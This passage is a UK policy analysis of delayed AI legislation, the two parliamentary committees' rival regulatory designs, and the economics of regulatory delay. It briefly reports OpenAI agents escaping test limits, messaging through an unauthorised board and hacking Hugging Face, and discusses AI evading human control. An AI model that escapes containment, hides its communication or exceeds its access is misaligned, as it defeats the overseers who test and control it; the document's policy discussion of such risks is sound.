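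AISI survived the change, but the episode illustrates a worry Lord Tarassenko had raised in the June debate. He said AISI was only a unit inside the technology department, so a future government could repurpose or close it overnight. He had proposed a bill to make it an independent body in law, but the bill was not drawn in the ballot that gives such bills time for debate.

### How much of the delay scope explains

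Each of the usual explanations fits part of the period from July 2024 to July 2026, and each has a gap.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Wider scope | Ministers had no settled copyright policy to put in a bill by May 2026 | The narrow bill had not appeared in the previous eleven months |
| US pressure | Britain sided with Washington in Paris, and lawyers expected a delay soon after | Evidence about motive is second-hand |
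| Changes of minister | Kyle had wanted a statute; Narayan preferred voluntary testing | Kyle had 14 months in office and introduced nothing |
| Fear of deterring companies | Ministers put growth and sovereignty first, and relied on developers' goodwill | Labour wanted growth just as much when it promised the law |

Of the reasons for the delay, the fear of deterring companies is the hardest to put a date on, because it was probably there throughout. In the June debate the Labour peer Baroness Alexander said that "the UK fears impeding growth", and Lord Young, a Conservative, thought heavy regulation would lose the country its place as third in the world in AI. This fear may also explain why US pressure worked, since nearly all the companies whose cooperation ministers wanted were American.

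The testing bill did not reach Parliament in the eleven months before Kyle widened it, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that scope was not the problem. The government promised the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in the same King's Speech of July 2024, and that bill took 16 months to reach Parliament even though it covers a single subject and has few opponents. By that standard, the testing bill was not yet late in June 2025. It became late because the government decided to wait for another session, partly because of copyright.

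South Korea's example counts against a general rule that broad laws are slow. Its AI Basic Act, which covers both high-impact uses and the largest models, took effect 18 months after Labour's promise, although the comparison overstates its speed because legislators there had started earlier. Lord Harper drew the opposite lesson from Britain's Online Safety Act, which began as a white paper in 2019 and became law in 2023 after long arguments over what it should cover. He wanted a short AI law that would only give existing regulators a duty to apply a set of principles.

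The most plausible explanation is that several causes combined. Fear of falling out of step with Washington slowed the narrow bill, and adding copyright then pushed it into the next session. By then Kyle had left, and his successors no longer wanted the bill's central power. On this account, widening the bill both delayed it by a year and deprived it of the minister who had most wanted it. Copyright can hardly be the whole explanation, since Kendall could have dropped it and gone back to the short version.

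None of this shows what would have happened if ministers had added bias instead of copyright. Copyright set two organised industries against each other over money, and one of them had determined allies in the Lords. Rules on biased hiring tools would have met resistance from thousands of employers objecting to the paperwork. The government has never published a draft of either version of the bill, so outsiders can't compare their clauses. The technology department's instructions to the government's legal drafters, if it sent any, would help show whether widening the bill held back a text on testing that was finished before June 2025, or delayed a bill that hardly existed because the department had never asked for a text.

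### A clause on cyberattacks and a wait for the G20

Events in the summer of 2026 revived the demand for a law. In July, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test, as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reminded Narayan in its letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people and might escape their control. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back it, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government refused but was "exploring" narrower measures on national security.

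Six days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs, asked for a broad law on AI and human rights in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). So one of Parliament's most active campaigners on both risks was pursuing them through two separate proposals.

At Labour's autumn conference, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect banned superintelligence already, partly because its copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. The minister was now using copyright as a reason not to have a bill, though it had earlier been a reason to expand it. Breese quotes John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, who thought Narayan overstated the law, because a developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is not the same as a ban.

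Then, on 19 October, the government moved quickly on a much smaller measure, proposing an amendment on AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help officials find out how cyber incidents involving AI happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes the clause as far broader. On her reading, if an energy company or a data centre used a model, its developer could count as a critical supplier wherever it was based. The government could then inspect the developer, test its systems, order it to run its own tests, and punish it for refusing.

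Smith, a critic of the clause, objects that ministers introduced it at almost the last stage, when Parliament had little chance to examine it. If she is right about the powers, they would restore part of the compulsory testing that ministers had given up, and that Narayan had defended doing without three months earlier, but only for models connected to essential services and mainly to prevent cyberattacks. The clause would bind nobody at first, because the details depend on a consultation and further regulations. It does support the view that narrow measures advance faster, although ministers added it to a bill that the government had announced more than two years before.

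On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", at which AI might improve itself without human control. Three years earlier, the science committee had advised people not to think of AI as producing machines capable of self-improvement. Burnham read from a letter he had just received from AISI, whose experts were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could outgrow people's capacity to control them. He added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives the transcript.

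Burnham proposed four "guardrails" in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check their work. And the public must be able to trust that AI is a force for good and that bad actors can't get hold of it. Read generously, the last guardrail could include discrimination, but Burnham explained it in terms of science, medicine and misuse. He also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. In principle, it could weigh both bias and catastrophic risk.

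Burnham did not promise a bill. He first wants international agreement on principles, in a "Manchester Compact" that G20 countries would adopt at their summit in November 2027, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He conceded that governments might have to act before then. Going abroad first makes sense because most frontier developers are foreign and a model released elsewhere can reach Britain in seconds. But the project had already grown to cover more subjects, and this plan adds more countries. The G20 includes the United States and China and works by consensus, and its declarations do not bind companies.

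If ministers wait for the compact, Parliament could not start considering a British AI bill until more than three years after Labour promised one. When Burnham spoke, the cyber bill had been in Parliament for a year and he was still promising to pass it. An AI bill that moved no faster would become law around the end of 2028 at the earliest, a few months before the next general election is due.

People who face biased decisions have no comparable date. In its reply to the human rights committee on 20 November, the government stressed the role of existing regulators, Business Quarter reported. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), dated 1 December, complained that no reply had come, apparently because its signatories had not seen it. On a smaller scale, the government has been consulting since July on software that employers use to monitor workers and make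 decisions about them, with options that range from guidance to regulation. The consultation is unrelated to frontier models, and the government started it without waiting for the AI bill.

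## One AI regulator or several

While ministers hesitated over an AI bill, two parliamentary committees proposed their own alternatives. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, published its proposals on 14 September 2026. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, made up of MPs, published its own nine weeks later. Both want to protect people's rights and restrain the most dangerous models. The human rights committee would do this with one bill and one AI regulator, while the business committee would use several laws and a strategy to connect them.

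### One bill and one regulator

The Joint Committee on Human Rights collected more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings. It heard about AI that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and cameras that scan people's faces in public without their consent. Because this is mostly testimony, it is good evidence that such tools are in use and do harm, but not of how often they go wrong. That would be hard to establish, because people often don't know that AI has affected them.

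The Joint Committee on Human Rights' main legal complaint is that UK law puts responsibility in the wrong place. The law mostly applies when somebody uses an AI system, so it falls on deployers. Large developers can pass liability on to these customers, who often have less power and are less able to spot a fault. The committee says regulators can't test AI systems before release or stop a release they think too dangerous.

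The committee also criticised how responsibility is scattered. At least 13 UK regulators have some role in AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026), but none deals only with AI, and no single body coordinates them. Someone who suspects that software has treated her unfairly may have to work out which regulator to complain to before she knows what the software did.

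Rijo (2026) explains in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law* that the bill the committee wants would sort AI systems by risk. Tools for shopping or party planning would carry light duties. A system with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use it. Everyone in the supply chain would have to take care to prevent harm, in proportion to their role, and deployers would have to tell people about AI that significantly affects them. Having a human sign off a decision would not by itself count as meaningful human involvement.

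The committee would ban some uses of AI, including subliminal techniques and software that infers people's emotions. It would also ban developing very powerful systems that risk causing widespread and very serious harm, including any with the capacity to "evade effective human control". So one of the strictest proposals on catastrophic risk comes from a committee on human rights. But it left the exact list of bans to a public consultation, and officials would need a workable test for when a system is powerful enough to be illegal.

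The committee proposes a single statute covering both bias and catastrophic risk, enforced by a single independent regulator. The regulator would receive complaints, monitor harm, write codes of practice and punish wrongdoing, and it could take a system off the market.

### Ten gaps and five approaches

The business committee heard from different people. In October it questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, then representatives of four large AI companies, and finally AISI and senior officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). That may help explain why its report, *Guardrails for growth*, is mostly about frontier models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found ten gaps in the UK's arrangements:

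1. no definition of acceptable harms and levels of risk
2. no legal power to obtain access to models
3. no independent check on developers' safety claims
4. too little control over training, containment and companies' internal use of models before release
5. no evidence of safety before release
6. no compulsory reporting of incidents
7. no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment
8. weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as a model that anyone can download
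9. inadequate liability and compensation
10. too little protection for whistleblowers

The committee thinks closing these gaps may take five "interlocking" approaches, because each is limited on its own. Parliament would pass targeted laws against known risks, place a general duty on AI developers to prevent harm, create a framework of digital rights, and make harmful misuse of models a crime. The government would also seek an international convention on AI safety.

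Bias would come mainly under the digital rights framework, which is meant to give people protections and remedies. The committee's chapter on that framework is two pages long, compared with fourteen pages on the ten gaps, so officials turning the report into law would have much more to work with on frontier models than on hiring tools.

The committee noted that AISI is not a regulator and wanted to protect the voluntary cooperation its work relies on. This suggests that a separate regulator should have the power to halt a model. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* also argues that AISI should be an independent technical body without regulatory powers. ControlAI, a campaign group, instead proposes turning AISI into the frontier regulator. Companies might be less open with testers who can punish them, which favours separation. But a separate regulator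 would have to either hire its own experts, who are scarce, or wait for AISI to explain its findings.

The business committee also asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new laws would work together. This matters because there are five approaches, and ministers could pass the frontier law, announce that they had dealt with AI, and never return to digital rights. The Tony Blair Institute saw a similar danger and wanted any narrow safety bill presented explicitly as only a first part of what was needed.

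### The government's answers

The government's reply to the human rights committee was due on 14 November. Business Quarter reported a reply on 20 November, but Open Rights Group wrote on 1 December that the government had still not issued one. The AI minister, Narayan, had already argued in April, in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the UK should regulate the "vast majority" of AI systems at the point of use. Baroness Lloyd defended the same position in the Lords in June.

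If the business committee's report has the usual two-month deadline, the government has until January 2027 to reply. Ministers have given mixed signals. In September, Narayan (2026) told the committee's chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, was less encouraging in December, telling the BBC that a UK law could cut Britain off from the newest models and that an AI law was "not something any one country could pass" (Constantin, 2026). He presumably meant that a national law would not work against foreign developers, since South Korea has passed an AI law.

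### A biased prison tool

Suppose, in an invented example, that the prison service buys software that scores prisoners for their risk of violence, and staff use the scores to decide who goes to a higher-security prison. Among prisoners who never become violent, the software wrongly flags 15 percent of those who are Black and 10 percent of those who are white. A prison with 100 such Black prisoners and 300 such white prisoners would have 15 and 30 false alarms. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large nearly one time in five, so the governor would have little reason to suspect the software. Across a hundred identical prisons, chance would almost never produce the same gap, which is why somebody has to collect the results nationally.

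Under the human rights committee's design, the AI regulator could act before the prison service used the software, because a tool that affects where people are imprisoned would almost certainly count as high-risk. The regulator could refuse approval until the developer supplied error rates for each ethnic group. If the bias appeared only later, prisoners would know that the software was being used and where to complain, and the regulator could order the prison service to stop using it.

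Refusing to approve a tool would prevent the harm, but an investigation after complaints might take months. Rijo points out that the committee did not draft clauses, so Parliament would have to set the deadlines. Parliament would also have to decide whether tools already in use need approval. If they don't need it, the prisoners the committee heard about would have to rely on complaints.

The business committee's frontier regulator would probably have no role, since a program that scores prisoners on a few dozen facts is not a frontier model. The case would go to existing regulators. The EHRC, the equality regulator, can assess whether a public body has properly considered how its decisions affect different groups, and the Information Commissioner's Office can examine the use of prisoners' data. Both would normally act only after the software was in use and they had heard about the problem.

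New digital rights might let a prisoner see and challenge his own score, but the bias is visible only across many prisons. The proposed duty on developers to prevent harm could be more useful, because it would give them a reason to compare groups before selling the software. For that to happen, Parliament would have to count discrimination as a harm and apply the duty to ordinary software companies as well as frontier developers.

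### A frontier model that fails a safety test

Suppose AISI tests a frontier model ten days before its planned release and finds that it gives novices substantial help with making a biological weapon. The developer disputes the result. At present AISI could advise the company to wait but couldn't force it to, a weakness that Ritchie emphasises in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*.

The human rights committee's regulator could refuse to approve the model if the law treated a biological attack as a threat to human rights. It surely should, since the victims would die. The company could not release the model in the UK without approval, so the regulator would not have to hurry. Under the business committee's design, the company would have to provide evidence of safety, somebody independent would check it, and a regulator could halt the release. If the law let the company go ahead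 unless the regulator objected, officials would have ten days to review the disputed test and issue an order that could survive a court challenge.

When models must be evaluated before release, what happens if the regulator misses its deadline matters more than the number of regulators. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised an American proposal under which a government centre must evaluate models before release but can't block them. If the centre misses its deadline, the developer can release the model anyway. The institute concluded that the strength of such a rule is limited by the evaluator's capacity to keep up.

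Suppose a regulator must test 40 models a year, and each test occupies a team for six weeks. A team that works 48 weeks a year can test eight models, so the regulator would need five teams. With only three, it would test 24 models and leave 16 untested at the end of the year. Those 16 would be delayed if the law forbids release without approval, or released untested if the law allows release after a deadline. For comparison, AISI had tested just over 30 models by April 2026, about two and a half years after its founding.

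A check before release can also come too late. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped their test limits, communicated through an unauthorised message board and hacked the model-hosting site Hugging Face, according to a letter by the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. This did not depend on a sale to any customer. The business committee addresses this danger directly in the fourth gap it identifies, which covers training, containment and internal use. The human rights committee would ban the development of the most dangerous systems and require care during design, but its approval process starts only when somebody wants to supply or use a system.

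Neither regulator could do much about a dangerous model that a foreign company had already released for anyone to download. Either could punish British companies for using the model, but a criminal could keep a copy. The business committee pointed out that American and Chinese firms, outside the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models, which is partly why it also wants an international convention.

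| | Human rights committee's design | Business committee's design |
|---|---|---|
| **Biased prison tool** | | |
| Who acts | AI regulator | Equality and data protection regulators, or prisoners themselves |
| Power | Refuse approval, withdraw the tool, punish | Existing powers, perhaps with new digital rights and a duty on the developer |
| Speed | Before use for a new tool; after complaints for an old one | After somebody notices |
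| **Frontier model that fails a test** | | |
| Who acts | AI regulator | Frontier regulator, with evidence from testers |
| Power | Refuse approval, or apply the ban | Restrict or halt deployment |
| Speed | Release waits for the decision | At once if safety evidence is a condition of release; otherwise officials must act before the release date |

The human rights committee's design is better for the prison tool, mainly because somebody would check the tool before use. For the frontier model, either design could work, and the business committee has thought harder about what can go wrong inside a company. Parliament could also get the prison check without a single regulator, by giving the EHRC the same power of approval and the money to use it.

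### Gaps and duplicated work

With several regulators, a fault in an AI system may go unexamined even if each regulator does its job properly. A prison inspector can ask how staff use a score but may have no authority over the company that designed it. The EHRC may have that authority but no data scientist to interpret the company's answers.

Several regulators may also duplicate each other's work. If one company sells scoring software to prisons, landlords and benefit offices, three regulators may each spend months learning how the software works, and the company must answer three sets of questions. The regulators' orders might also conflict. A single regulator could study the software once and apply what it learned to every customer.

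These are good reasons to share knowledge. At a human rights committee hearing in February 2026, the regulators warned that legal powers alone were not enough and asked for more money and closer cooperation, Computer Weekly reported. They did not, however, say that a merger would solve their problems. Without enough staff, an AI regulator would only be the fourteenth body with a role in AI, and people unsure where to complain would have one more to choose from.

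Parliament has not always wanted a central regulator. In *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* (2024), MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee judged the sector-by-sector approach to be right. In *Will UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, however, the law firm Gilbert + Tobin interpreted the final report as a sign that the MPs thought the government's approach was unravelling.

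### Expertise, capture and neglect

A single AI regulator would know more about AI than about prisons, medicine or lending. To judge the prison software, officials need to know how staff respond to a high score and what happens to a prisoner who moves to a stricter regime. They could learn this from prison inspectors, but a single regulator was supposed to make such cooperation between bodies unnecessary.

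In the Lords debate of June 2026 (Hansard), Baroness Alexander predicted regulation across all sectors and compared AI with nuclear technology, because both have many uses, some of them dangerous. The comparison is useful, but it doesn't favour a single regulator. In England, a specialist body licenses nuclear reactors, while the health regulator checks how hospitals use radiation on patients. The physics is much the same, but the government divided the work by what could go wrong.

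A single regulator is also an attractive target for capture, which happens when officials come to serve the industry they are supposed to control. Capture can happen without corruption, because frontier companies have most of the relevant information and can offer officials well-paid jobs. In 2024, a Lords committee wanted stronger governance and transparency at the technology department and AISI to guard against capture, according to Burges Salmon's *Large language models and generative AI House of Lords report*.

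Industry influence remains a worry. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 while intending to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it related to AI. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this a "clear conflict of interest" in the September letter. ARIA is not a regulator, and the letter did not accuse Clifford of misusing ARIA's information. But the case illustrates how small a group of people moves between senior roles in British AI policy and the AI companies. Several regulators would be harder for one industry to influence, though a small regulator for frontier AI would deal with the same few companies and have much the same problem.

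Neglect is a danger more particular to a policy that covers both bias and catastrophic risk. When one organisation has two jobs, its managers tend to favour the one where ministers and newspapers will blame them for failure. AISI lost its role on bias in 2025. A single AI regulator could likewise neglect bias after the next alarm about a frontier model, even if the statute still listed both jobs.

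A single regulator can also neglect the rare disaster in favor of more frequent harms. The UK's Financial Services Authority once regulated both how banks treated their customers and whether they could survive a crisis. After the banking crisis of 2008, critics argued that it had concentrated too much on customers and too little on the risk of collapse. In 2013, two regulators took over its work, one for each job. The parallel with AI is close, because one job concerned frequent harm to individuals and the other a rare disaster. Giving each job its own budget within one regulator would reduce the danger of neglect, although managers could still assign their best people to the more fashionable job.

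### Separate regulators with a duty to coordinate

The two financial regulators have a legal duty to coordinate, and the one responsible for banks' safety can block any action by the other that might endanger the financial system. Parliament could arrange AI regulation similarly, with a new regulator for frontier models and a better-funded EHRC for bias. Each would have to tell the other when it found a fault in a model they both oversaw or ordered a change to such a model. Both could use AISI's testers instead of competing for the same few experts.

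This would preserve most of the advantages of specialisation, and it fits the business committee's request for a strategy that connects separate laws. It would also make somebody clearly responsible for each of the two test cases. But the boundary would not always be obvious. Ritchie's examples of harms that need action on the model itself range from sexual conversations with children to biological weapons, so even a frontier regulator would have to handle some everyday harm.

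Suppose, this time, that the prison software runs on a frontier model. The EHRC finds the bias and asks the frontier regulator to make the developer correct it. The frontier regulator worries that retraining might weaken the model's safeguards against misuse, so it wants new safety tests first. Both positions are reasonable, and both bodies are obeying their duty to coordinate, but prisoners continue to receive biased scores while the two bodies correspond.

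A well-written law could avoid this delay by letting the EHRC suspend the prison software immediately without changing the model. The frontier regulator would need a similar power to halt a dangerous model before consulting. Each regulator could then stop the harm within its remit, and they could argue about the permanent remedy later.

Other weaknesses are harder to fix through better drafting. An official can satisfy a duty to consult by sending a document the day before a decision. The EHRC has a small budget and few technical staff, so it might be unable to respond usefully to a frontier regulator's 200-page evaluation. The frontier regulator might also refuse to share a biological test for security reasons, even if the test had also revealed something about bias. If both bodies missed a problem, each could tell Parliament that it had expected the other to find it.

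Somebody would also have to settle disputes. The Cabinet committee on AI that Burnham created could do so quickly, but ministers would then be deciding what independent regulators may order. That would be especially awkward in the prison case, because the government would be using the biased software.

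## How delay could affect a country's standing in AI

Regulatory delay may be changing the UK's position in AI while its politicians debate who should regulate the technology. This delay is the time between a government signalling that it will regulate and the rules becoming binding. For the UK's promised law on frontier models, it began in July 2024 and has no end date.

A country's standing in AI has at least four parts. Its research depends on the scientists it can train, attract and equip. Investment pays for companies, data centres and products. Influence is the ability to shape the rules that other countries and foreign companies follow. Access means that people in the country can use the best models and its officials can test them. A country can gain in one part and lose in another. The UK gained influence in 2023 by hosting the first world summit on AI safety, but in June 2026 the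 US cut off the UK's access to Anthropic's newest models. The UK had no AI law at either time.

When a government promises a law but publishes no text, companies have to guess what it will require. This makes delay different from light regulation, because companies can plan if a government convincingly rules out new laws.

### Uncertainty and investment

Suppose a company can spend £100 million on an AI project in a country that has promised an AI law (all figures are invented). The project would return £130 million under a light law or £80 million under a strict one, and the two are equally likely. If the company invests now, it gets back £105 million on average, a profit of £5 million.

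The company could instead wait a year to learn what the law requires, and invest only if the law is light. It would make £30 million half the time and nothing the other half, or £15 million on average. Since the profit comes a year later, the company discounts it at 10 percent a year, to about £13.6 million. Waiting is the better choice, even though the project is profitable on average.

The result changes if the project would return £105 million under the strict law. Investing now would then be worth £17.5 million on average. A company that waited would go ahead under either law, so it would make the same average profit a year later, worth about £15.9 million today.

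| Return under the strict law | Average profit from investing now | Average profit from waiting a year | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| £80 million | £5 million | £13.6 million | Wait |
| £97.3 million | £13.6 million | £13.6 million | No difference |
| £105 million | £17.5 million | £15.9 million | Invest now |

Uncertainty therefore deters this company only if the strict law would cause more than a small loss and is reasonably likely to pass. Even with a return of only £80 million under that law, the company should invest now if it thinks the law has less than a 12 percent chance of passing. Anyone who blames delay for lost investment should be able to name a plausible law that would have made the project unprofitable.

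The example leaves out competitors. If waiting gave a rival a head start that cut the company's profit under the light law from £30 million to less than £11 million, the company should invest now instead. A loss that large is realistic in AI, where a product can be out of date within months.

It also leaves out other countries. Suppose the company can build only one project, and a second country has a settled law under which the project would return £115 million. Building there earns £15 million at once, more than the £13.6 million from waiting at home. A settled, moderately strict law can therefore attract more investment than a promised law that might turn out to be lighter. But if a country quickly passed a law so strict that the project returned only £80 million, the company would not build there, even though the uncertainty had ended.

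Passing a law does not always settle the rules, either. The EU postponed its rules on high-risk uses after companies had begun to prepare for them, and Colorado replaced its first AI law before it took effect. Investors who have seen this may keep waiting even after a law passes.

Rules on bias would probably make few projects unprofitable, because a company can usually test and correct a hiring tool for much less than the product is worth. The exceptions are products that a law might ban, such as the emotion-reading software that the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants to prohibit. Possible frontier laws vary far more, from a duty to report incidents to a ban on developing some systems. Uncertainty about a British frontier law matters more to companies that do their research in Britain, such as Google DeepMind, than to a developer that trains its models in America and sells them worldwide,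 which would risk only its British sales.

### Following other countries' rules

If a country regulates late, its companies may already be following foreign rules. In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford named one form of this the Brussels effect. The EU's market is so large that most global companies won't leave it, so they make products that meet European rules. If making one version is cheaper than making several, they sell the European version everywhere, and people outside Europe get products shaped by rules their own governments never passed. Other governments may then copy the European text, because their largest companies already comply with it.

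Whether a company follows a European rule everywhere depends largely on the cost of making separate versions. Suppose that following the rule for all customers would cost a company £4 million a year more than following it only in Europe. The company will follow the rule everywhere if maintaining a second version for the rest of the world would cost £6 million a year, but it will make two versions if the second would cost £1 million.

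The Brussels effect is likely to be strong for frontier models. A developer can't cheaply train a separate model for each country, so if it tests a model and strengthens its safeguards for Europe, British users will probably benefit too. The effect on bias is mixed. A software company that removes a bias from its hiring tool may sell the corrected tool everywhere, but an employer can easily explain its decisions to applicants in Paris while refusing to do so for applicants in Leeds.

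In August 2023, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned that if the UK did not act quickly, other jurisdictions, mainly the EU and the United States, would "steal a march". Those jurisdictions' rules might then become the default, even if they were less effective than what the UK could offer.

The warning has only partly come true. The UK did not act quickly, and the EU passed the first broad AI law. But by December 2026 no country's rules had become the world's default. The American federal rules lasted until January 2025. South Korea's law is as broad as the EU's but has a different threshold, duties and fines. The UK has not copied the EU's law either, and its ministers have worried more about staying in step with Washington.

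The EU's rules bind frontier developers that sell there, so the UK may get some of the benefit of European safety work without paying for it. This is an advantage of regulating late. However, the UK does not get the EU's information about serious incidents, because developers must report them to the EU's AI Office but have no duty to tell the UK's AISI.

An early British law also probably would not have become the default. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) says that the UK lacks the EU's "market-shaping power", America's direct influence over the AI industry and China's economic weight. Other governments could still have copied a British law, but foreign companies would have had less reason to apply it worldwide.

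Britain has relied more on expertise and diplomacy. Ritchie and colleagues note that it delivered the first major international declaration on AI safety that both the United States and China signed. This suggests that a country can have influence for a time without an AI law. According to SCL, a House of Lords committee warned in 2024 that Britain could lose international influence by focusing too narrowly on safety.

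Prime Minister Andy Burnham now hopes to use the UK's presidency of the G20 in the same way. He wants independent experts to check developers' work, and in the transcript published by Byrne, he suggested they might do so from inside the companies. Less than a week later, his business secretary opposed making independent tests a legal duty in Britain. The two positions are compatible if Britain intends to act once other countries do, but Britain will find it harder to persuade them to adopt a rule it won't adopt first.

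### Trust and adoption

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that Britain will get the full benefit of AI only if people, businesses and public bodies trust it, and that recent incidents have damaged this trust. On this view, better rules would help companies sell AI as well as restrain them. According to the committee, AI could add up to £38 billion to output each year and make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years.

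Those sums come from applying a growth estimate by four economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, to the current size of the British economy. In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) reach this estimate by multiplying three quantities: how much AI improves performance on a task, the share of tasks it can help with, and the share of businesses that use it in their main work. They set the first at 30 percent, based on three experiments with workers, and vary the other two.

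They project that AI will add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to the UK's growth in labour productivity, or output per unit of work. The committee's £38 billion implies an economy of about £2.9 trillion. Growth of 1.3 percent a year for ten years would make that economy about 14 percent larger, which is the £400 billion. Growth of 0.4 percent a year would add about £120 billion over the same period.

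| | Slow adoption | Rapid adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier technology whose spread it follows | Electricity | Mobile phones |
| Businesses using AI in their main work by 2034 | About 30% | About 60% |
| Assumed abilities of AI | Language models of 2023 | The same models with additional software |
| Extra UK productivity growth per year | 0.4 points | 1.3 points |
| Extra output after ten years | About £120 billion | About £400 billion |

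None of the three quantities measures regulation or trust, so the £400 billion does not estimate what better rules would bring. Part of the gap between the two columns comes from more capable AI, which British rules would hardly affect. Rules could matter by changing how many businesses use AI. If they raised adoption in the slow scenario by a tenth, from 30 to 33 percent, and the productivity gain rose in proportion, the economy would be about £12 billion larger after ten years. That would be worthwhile, but it is 3 percent of the committee's headline figure, and nobody has shown that rules would raise adoption that much.

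The projection is also uncertain. Filippucci and colleagues estimated current British adoption from the country's digital infrastructure, skills and mix of industries, because comparable survey data did not exist. They cite other forecasts as low as 0.1 points a year, which would add only about £30 billion to the British economy after ten years. But they start from what language models could do in 2023, so their figures may now be too low. Their advice to governments covers fast internet, data centres, skills, competition and retraining, but not safety law.

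The argument about trust also depends on rules changing what people do. A company may buy AI because its rivals have, even if its customers distrust it, and an employee may have no choice about using it. Some businesses might take strict rules as a sign that AI is dangerous. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is right that a widely distrusted technology spreads less easily, but it goes too far in treating trust as necessary for AI to spread.

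Trust is most likely to matter where the buyer is legally responsible for the result. An employer that fears a discrimination claim may refuse to buy any hiring tool until it knows which tests would satisfy a court, so a clear rule on bias could increase sales. Rules on frontier AI would protect trust less directly, by preventing an accident that frightened people away from AI altogether. A British law can provide only part of that protection, since an accident at an American company would frighten British customers too.

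The committee thinks Britain could also lead the world in exporting AI assurance, the testing and checking of AI systems for clients. A law requiring such checks would create customers at home. Until Parliament passes one, British testing companies have to rely more on voluntary buyers and on foreign customers whose governments require tests.

### The advantages of waiting

Governments can learn from one another's mistakes. A country that waited has avoided the problems that led the EU and Colorado to revise their AI laws and South Korean legislators to propose changes to theirs.

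A government that delays can learn only from rules that are already in force. Employers do not have to follow the EU's rules on high-risk uses until December 2027, so a government that wants to know whether those rules reduce bias will have to wait until at least 2028. The EU's rules for frontier AI started earlier, but a few years without a disaster would be very weak evidence that they work.

Waiting also lets harm continue. Suppose a hurried law on hiring tools would prevent 2,000 unfair rejections a year, and a better law, ready two years later, would prevent 4,000 a year. After four years, each would have prevented 8,000, and the later law would then move ahead. But if Parliament passed the hurried law and raised it to the better law's standard after two years, the four-year total would be 12,000. The case for waiting therefore depends on early laws being hard to amend. The EU amended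 its AI law just under two years after it entered into force, so amendment is possible, although a government with little parliamentary time may never do it.

This calculation is less useful for catastrophic risk, because no later law could make up for a disaster that happened during the wait. But a law on frontier AI is more likely to go out of date, since a compute threshold or test that Parliament writes into law might be useless a year later. Ritchie and colleagues propose a flexible regulator that applies general principles to the most advanced AI development. Parliament could create such a regulator now and let it update the tests, instead of waiting for AI to change more slowly.

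Supporters of waiting also hope that light rules will attract companies. Whether this is likely depends on where other countries' laws apply. The EU's law covers foreign companies that sell AI in Europe, so a company that moved from Paris to London would still have to comply when selling to European customers. It would gain little from Britain having no such law unless it sold mainly to British customers.

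Laws on how companies develop AI are more likely to affect where they work. If the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, is right that copyright law rules out training a frontier language model in Britain, developers already have a reason to train elsewhere, and delaying the safety law further will not remove that reason. A ban on developing superintelligence could also drive some researchers abroad, but a duty to check hiring tools for bias before selling them would give them no reason to leave.

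Light rules may attract some companies that do not improve a country's standing. If a country became the easiest place to sell untested hiring tools, it would mostly expose its own job applicants to them. A careless frontier developer based there could endanger people everywhere, and other governments might trust the country's advice on safety less.

### Access to frontier models

On 6 December 2026, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave a different reason not to act alone. He told the BBC that if Britain passed its own law, it might find it had "lost access to the frontier models". Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, reports that Reynolds opposed a legal duty to let independent experts test models before release. He thought that having rules but no companies to regulate would be as bad as having all the companies and no rules.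 Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, reports that he also said making the risks go away was "not as easy" as passing a law.

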